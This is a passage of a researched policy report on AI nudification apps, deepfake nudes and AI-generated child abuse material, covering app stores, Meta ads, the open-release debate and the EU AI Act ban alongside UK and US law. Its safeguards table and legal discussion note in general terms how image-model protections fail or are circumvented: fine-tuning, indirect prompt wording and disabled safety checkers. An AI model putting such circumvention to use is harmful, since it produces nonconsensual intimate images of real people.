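Other apps do the same thing without advertising it. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another person's body. Although marketed as harmless fun, 109 of them produced fake nudes of people without their consent, and 16 more refused only some of the attempts. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying AI models had no protection against this use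 and that neither the developers nor the stores took the necessary precautions.

The Tech Transparency Project, a Washington research group that investigates large technology companies, searched the stores more broadly. It found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in pictures, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Together the apps had more than 700 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, of which the stores take a share. Some of the apps have many innocent uses, so the number of people who made fake nudes must be much smaller than the number of downloads.

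The Tech Transparency Project reports in *Dangerous by Design* that the stores' search functions led users to such apps, and that the stores had approved some of them for minors. Apple removed 15 apps after the group and Bloomberg News raised the matter, and Google said it had suspended many of the apps.

The trade also runs on websites and through bots on Telegram, a messaging service. Ten of the leading websites together had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, about 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* reports that some Telegram users recruit customers for the bots and claim to earn a 40% commission. It cites an AI Forensics study that identified 24,671 active users in the groups it followed.

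Nudify tools probably have far fewer operators than names. ISD, a research organisation that studies online harm, found in *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that the websites rely on a few groups of connected operators with shared hosting and branding. Most of the Telegram bots accept a virtual currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's store, which lets the bots avoid the checks of ordinary payment companies. Having so few operators should make enforcement easier, since a hosting or payment company that drops one may close many sites. But a group that loses one brand can move its customers to another.

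### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

These businesses find many of their customers through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, although its rules prohibit advertisements for such apps. In September 2026, AI Forensics reported more than 444 linked apps and over 84,000 advertisements on Meta.

Other investigators counted fewer advertisements, over shorter periods or in one part of the trade. ISD found more than 600 identical advertisements aimed at British users between April and July 2025. The Tech Transparency Project traced about 7,600 advertisements to a single company, GatherOne, which places advertisements on Meta for Chinese firms. Adding these counts together would probably count some advertisements more than once.

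The company that pays for an advertisement is often not the one that made the app. Greece Fact Check (2026) found third-party marketing firms among the payers, and in many cases Meta's public records didn't show who was behind the app. Meta sued a Hong Kong company over one group of apps in June 2025, and Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) identified two more companies that appeared to be linked to those apps. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by the network analysis company Graphika, describes four networks of Facebook pages whose advertisements often listed harmless-looking web addresses that led to the real service.

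Disguises like these explain only some of Meta's failures. According to Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, at least 5,909 of the ads in its 2026 sample promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported on and shared with Meta. Meta could have stopped roughly half of the sample without any AI by checking ads against a list of known names.

Meta told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against these apps and that advertisers who break its rules can lose their accounts. GatherOne said it follows Meta's policies and would stop opening advertising accounts for nudification and face-swapping services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China-linked AI ‘nudify’ ads flooded Facebook and Instagram, watchdog says* (2026). Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that accounts in the network were still advertising. The report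 suggests that Meta tolerates the violations because GatherOne brings in so much business, which GatherOne puts at more than 30,000 advertisements a month. That motive is plausible, but the volume of business doesn't prove it.

The advertisements can themselves be illegal. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (September 2026) reported that the Tech Transparency Project had found 332 advertisements on Meta that year containing AI-generated CSAM. Some used photographs of real children, including a young member of a European royal family, and Meta took days to remove them. Meta could have screened these pictures with the same kinds of classifier that AI companies use on theirs.

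### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The IWF's analysts search for abuse material online and confirm what each item shows. In January 2026 the charity reported that it had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse during 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

The more than 260-fold increase means little on its own because the starting number was so small. The total also depends on where the analysts looked, and it includes only what they found and confirmed. Still, a change in search methods is unlikely to explain most of a rise this large. Realistic video generators became widely available during the same period, and offenders evidently adopted them quickly.

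People can rarely tell which model made a video, so nobody knows how many of the 3,440 videos came from open-weight models and how many from commercial services. Offenders have an obvious reason to prefer open-weight models, which don't block their requests or report them.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release can argue that much of the research on image safety depended on it. Rando and colleagues could work out which phrases the Stable Diffusion safety checker looked for only because anyone could examine the program. Qi and colleagues built SafeGuider on the same family of models. Creţu and colleagues needed to choose the training data for their experiments, which a commercial chatbot would not have let them do.

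Open models also have ordinary uses. A hospital can run one without sending patients' photographs to an outside company, and an artist can use one to make lawful nudes that a commercial service keeps blocking. Open-weight monitors such as gpt-oss-safeguard let small companies filter their own services cheaply.

Supporters add that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. Grok was closed, and it published millions of sexualised images. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on such policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

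Critics reply that a company can repair a closed service, as X partly did with Grok in January, but not a model that people have already downloaded. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants fine-tuned to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Not all of those downloads led to sexual images, but the women could not remove their likeness from any of the copies.

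Developers' voluntary commitments don't settle the dispute. Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models, signed up to the 2024 recommendations along with OpenAI, Meta and Google. One of the main measures is removing children from the training data, but evidence from Creţu and colleagues suggests this achieves least for the models where it is most needed. The recommendations also ask companies to keep their services from spreading tools made for this abuse. The advertisements Meta has run and the apps in Google's store show that both companies are far from doing so.

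The two sides differ most on how much harm another release would add. If capable models are already in circulation, withholding the next one may hinder researchers and artists a great deal and offenders very little. This argument was stronger when the models made only crude pictures. The growth in AI-generated abuse videos suggests that offenders benefit from better models, so new releases can still add harm.

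Whether to release a model openly should also depend on what it does. A monitor or classifier can't make an abusive picture, so there is little reason to keep one closed for this reason. The case for release is weakest for a model that can edit a photograph, preserve the person's face and draw realistic nudity, because people can use it to make fake nude images of someone without training it further.

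Websites that host models still have some control over who can get them after release. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models that generate images of real people, under pressure from payment companies. People who already had the files kept them, but new users could no longer get them from the site.

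## What the law requires of image generators

Most laws on fake intimate pictures apply only after someone has made one, and either punish the person who publishes it or make websites take it down. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has also banned companies from supplying systems that undress people in images without their consent or make child sexual abuse material.

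### Who the ban covers

The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that mostly delays and simplifies other parts of the AI Act. It added two points to Article 5, which lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids outright. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. One point covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The other covers CSAM.

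The main duty falls on providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, even free of charge. Providers outside the EU are covered if they supply the system there, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against such material and, without significant technical modification, makes it as "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

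A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. A pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate therefore doesn't break the AI Act, although he may well commit a crime under national law. The exception for personal use probably covers most of the people who make such pictures. Deployers break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material, so an advertising agency that gets an explicit picture by accident doesn't break it.

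The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €7 billion, and a small nudification business with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. A business that small might treat the fine as a running cost, so an order to withdraw its service would probably worry it more.

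### What counts as an intimate picture of a real person

Most of the details are in the recitals, the numbered reasons that legislators attach to an EU law. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces them in full.

The recitals explain "realistic" but do not define "identifiable". A depiction is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible way, even if the setting is absurd or the body isn't an accurate copy of the real one. A fake nude of a teacher on the moon would count, but a cartoon of her or a picture with a physically impossible body would not. The ban also excludes pictures that show no identifiable person, so companies can still offer nudes of invented adults.

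Under the ban, intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Partial nudity that reveals none of these is allowed unless the picture shows sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore does not cover many of the pictures that led to it. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico, the Grok pictures that caused outrage included fake ones of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. An ordinary bikini covers the listed parts, so a company could probably keep making such pictures without breaking this rule.

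Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and cover the particular picture or edit, so agreeing to one nude picture doesn't count as agreeing to another. If a system is meant to make intimate pictures of real people, the provider should also have a reliable way to collect consent from the person depicted and prove it later. There is an exception for doctors who need such an image to treat a patient who can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

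The ban also doesn't cover edits that don't expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act. For example, it allows someone to change the background of a nude photograph without the consent of the person in it. That person would need other laws to stop the picture from circulating.

### The separate rule for children

The rule on CSAM has no exception for consent and doesn't require an identifiable victim. It takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive, which includes realistic images of children and material showing someone who only appears to be a child. The law therefore covers sexual images of invented children, but not of invented adults.

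The one exception applies where national law gives someone a defence for handling such material. The recitals mention police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. The exception eases the legal obstacle to testing for CSAM only in countries that provide such a defence.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12, not the article, lists safeguards, and AI companies already use nearly all of them. The table pairs each safeguard with a known weakness.

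| Measure in recital 12 | Matching safeguard | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removing certain pictures from the training data | Fine-tuning can undo it |
| Refusal training | The language model declines the request | Less reliable in long conversations |
| Safe prompt design | Rewriting the user's request | Some nudity can remain |
| Prompt guardrails | Input filters | Indirect wording can get past them |
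| Output controls, classification and filtering | Output filters | They judge age poorly and can miss sexualised pictures without nudity |
| Usage restrictions | Terms of use and limits on certain edits | Users can lie about having permission |
| Abuse detection | Hash matching and account review | Hashes miss new pictures, and banned users can return |
| Notice and action | A way to report pictures and have the company respond | It starts only after someone has made the picture |

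A provider doesn't have to use every measure on the list. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of a forbidden picture. The provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the measures that need no significant technical modification. Adversarial prompts are clearly among these, since they need no modification at all. A company that had tested its filters only on plain requests would therefore have a weak case.

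In *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the law firm William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on contractual terms alone, because usage restrictions are only one of several measures in the recital. For general image tools, the firm says, the practical question is whether the provider can show that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's published tests are the right kind of evidence, but they don't include the failure rate for fake nudes of real people, which a regulator would want most.

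The article and the recital also set different standards. The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, while the recital accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A chatbot that stops more than 99% of harmful attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying, so its safeguards don't seem to meet the article's standard, though they may well meet the recital's. Regulators will probably follow the recital, because a strict reading of the article could ban almost every general image generator.

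The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The draft guidelines complement the Commission's non-binding guidelines on the older prohibitions. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the prohibitions mean.

### An app, a chatbot and a downloadable model

The law is easiest to apply to nudification apps. An app's intended purpose depends partly on its advertisements, so one that promises to undress women can't escape the law by forbidding this in its terms of use. It could operate lawfully only with the consent of the people depicted. Having the user tick a box isn't enough, because that records only the user's claim that the person consented.

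The stated purpose of a face-swapping app marketed as harmless fun isn't to make fake nudes, so an authority would need to show that they were a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and that the app's safeguards were inadequate. That shouldn't be hard for many of these apps, given how readily such apps made fake nudes in the Cornell and Georgetown tests.

General chatbots are harder to judge. If someone finds wording that makes a chatbot undress people in uploaded photographs and posts the wording on a forum, the result becomes reproducible because anyone can copy it. Whether the provider has broken the ban then depends on how good its safeguards were and how it responds, since it must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

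The company would probably comply if it had strong filters and blocked the new method within days, but probably not if the method still worked months later. The recitals set no deadline for the repair. They suggest that providers who keep control of a system, for example through a website, could track and report misuse. This is close to the account review some companies already do.

The AI Act might not apply to the person who posted the wording, because they could count as a private user. It would apply to someone who ran a paid service that sent customers' photographs to the chatbot with prompts that defeated its filters, because the Act's recitals expressly include deployers who get around safeguards.

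The ban is least clear for a model that anyone can download. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 5. However, the ban applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A developer who publishes an image editor with a working interface has clearly supplied a system, but one who publishes only the model's parameters could argue that someone else turned them into a system.

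If the ban does apply, much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Switching off a separate safety checker, as users of Stable Diffusion could, hardly seems significant. Fine-tuning takes more work, but Creţu and colleagues used it to restore what filtering had removed from their models, without training a new one from scratch. Developers could struggle to release any capable model openly if an authority treats fine-tuning as a minor change, but they may have a good defence if it counts as significant, even when it is easy and common.

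Corrective measures must also be reasonable given how the provider released the system. Recital 12 gives open-source releases as an example, apparently because nobody can recall a downloaded file. A developer could still publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one.

People who adapt open models may be easier to hold responsible. Anyone who removes the safeguards and supplies the result under their own name also becomes a provider under the AI Act. But someone who removes them only for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act does not apply to them.

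### Objections to the ban

Digital-rights groups agree that the harm is serious but object to parts of the law. In *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and seven other organisations argue that the ban relies on vague ideas of intimacy and sexual content, which could affect sex workers, consenting adults, sexual health information and security research. They also object to the emphasis on body parts and on whether someone is identifiable, because they see consent as the real issue.

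The final text answers some of this criticism. Consent is part of the definition, and the recitals exclude medical applications, invented people and artistic nudes that aren't realistic. The requirement for an identifiable person also seems reasonable, because a rule based on consent has to identify whose consent matters. But the groups are right about body parts. The ban may not cover a woman whose colleague generates an image of her in a bikini and a degrading pose without her consent.

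The warning about excessive filtering is also persuasive. A provider risks a large fine if it lets through too many forbidden pictures, but this law doesn't penalize wrongly blocking a breast-cancer leaflet or a life drawing. Filters can't detect consent, so cautious companies will probably refuse nearly all intimate edits of real people. That is good for photographs of strangers, but much less so for health education.

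The groups also worry that providers could be liable merely because someone can defeat or adapt a general system. They acknowledge that the final text distinguishes systems made for abuse from general ones with safeguards, but remain cautious. This fear seems exaggerated, because a single successful attack doesn't establish a breach if the provider's safeguards were adequate and it repairs the weakness.

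AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that signed the joint paper, had supported the ban itself in April. In its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that anyone who builds an application on another company's model and removes its safeguards should be liable, rather than the model's maker. This rule is sensible when removing the safeguards takes real effort, but if it takes only a minute, the maker knew or should have known that the protection would not last.

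The final text adopts most of the brief's definition of consent and its focus on systems without adequate safeguards. It leaves out a broader proposal that apps should obtain the consent of any real person they depict, except in art and satire. That rule would have covered the bikini pictures, but also a harmless edit of a family photograph.

EDRi objects that legislators added the bans to a package meant for technical simplification, although the AI Act already let the Commission propose changes to the list of prohibited practices each year. It adds that European companies can still export systems that they may not sell at home. Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the law with Arba Kokalari, defends the ban because victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding a picture of themselves. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's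 *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

Victims still carry much of the burden. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, describes a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites that host or link to fake pornography and similar material. The search connected 50 members with such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

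That figure includes pages that list a politician's name without showing a fake picture. The researchers found manipulated sexual pictures of only eight members, all women. Perhaps more relevant to the ban, they found pages for 22 members that put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. These pages don't make pictures themselves, so the ban on AI systems doesn't clearly cover them.

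Shultz and colleagues recommend extending the rules to these gateway pages and to the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve, and regulators to act without waiting for a complaint. Their case for extending the rules and for acting without a complaint is strong, since a victim may not know that a page or a picture of her exists.

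### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. It used the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how the services had assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women and what they did to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request can lead to an investigation and a fine but doesn't establish a breach, according to tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*.

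The Digital Services Act is probably a better tool than the AI Act for regulating app stores. Article 5 of the AI Act bans placing certain systems on the market, which the Act defines as making them available for the first time. The app's developer normally does that, and the store only distributes the app.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance with the ban itself for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for systems built into very large platforms. These would normally include ChatGPT and Grok's account on X. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a small nudification site that runs on someone else's model.

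Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed such an authority fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven countries had only temporary arrangements, according to UA.News. The Commission has written to national governments urging them to act. It could eventually start legal proceedings against Austria, krone.at's *KI-Deepfakes* reports. People can also go to court themselves or complain to an authority, but a complaint is of little use in a country that has not appointed one.

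On the day the ban began, Agora and Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, released the first audit. It found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

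The researchers gave each site a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused it because of its content, and eight began to undress the person without payment. Mantzarlis counted six sites that showed a nude result for free, but a press release from Green members of the European Parliament (Grüne, 2026) gives five for the same analysis. According to the release, nine of the ten sites mention consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

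The audit suggests that the sites had no effective safeguards, but it can't prove a breach. A nude of an invented person is outside the ban, and the researchers couldn't ethically upload a photograph of a real person who hadn't agreed. A site could have refused such a photograph, although that seems very unlikely. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators either inspect how the sites process photographs or permit tests with real photographs donated for the purpose. Inspection is better, because an operator could learn to recognise a small set of donated pictures.

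The sites also depend on companies that regulators can reach more easily than anonymous operators. All ten use Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, and eight let people log in with a Google account. At least five accept payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. At least two sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cloudflare doesn't become a site's provider just because people visit the site through it, so the ban itself doesn't make these suppliers responsible.

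### Duties in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States put more of their duties on the distribution of pictures than on the tools that make them.

| Law | Duty concerning generation | Duty concerning distribution |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ban on supplying or professionally using the forbidden systems; machine-readable marks on AI output | None under the nudification ban |
| EU Digital Services Act | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks from their own AI features | Large platforms must assess and reduce the spread of illegal material |
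| UK Online Safety Act | Limited, depending on how the chatbot works | Platforms must reduce and remove illegal content |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | None | Crime to publish non-consensual intimate pictures; platforms must remove them on request |

The Online Safety Act, the main British law on internet services, treats AI pictures that users share like other user content. But the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, the chatbot doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography (Mondaq, 2026). A chatbot that refuses nudity but generates a picture of a user's classmate in a bikini in a private conversation could meet all three conditions.

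The Act covers services that can produce pornography, but its main aim there is to protect children from seeing it, not to protect the people pictured. Ofcom has fined a nudification site for failing to check users' ages properly. The fine may keep children off the site, but an adult who passes the check can still make fake nude images of people he knows. In January, Ofcom began investigating whether Novi, the company behind the chatbot service Joi.com, kept children away from pornography.

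In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent. Unlike the EU ban, this applies to private users. In December 2025, the British government announced an offence of creating or supplying nudification tools, which targets the same businesses as the EU ban but through criminal law. Its Crime and Policing Bill had already included an offence of possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM. A possession offence can cover a model on someone's own computer, where providers' filters and EU fines have no effect.

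In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms where users share content to remove a non-consensual intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act doesn't ban a generator from making the picture or require the company behind it to install any filter.

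Shultz and colleagues contrast the 48-hour removal deadlines in the United States and Britain with the EU, whose rules set no fixed limit. For a victim whose picture is already spreading, the deadlines are more useful than a ban on the tool that made it. But the 48 hours start only when someone reports the picture, and copies can spread widely in that time.

Some American states go further than the federal law. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's law against unfair business practices. In 2025, California changed its law to make it easier to sue companies that knowingly help such sites operate, including suppliers that keep serving them after receiving evidence of what they do. Shultz and colleagues want hosts and payment companies in Europe to bear similar responsibility.
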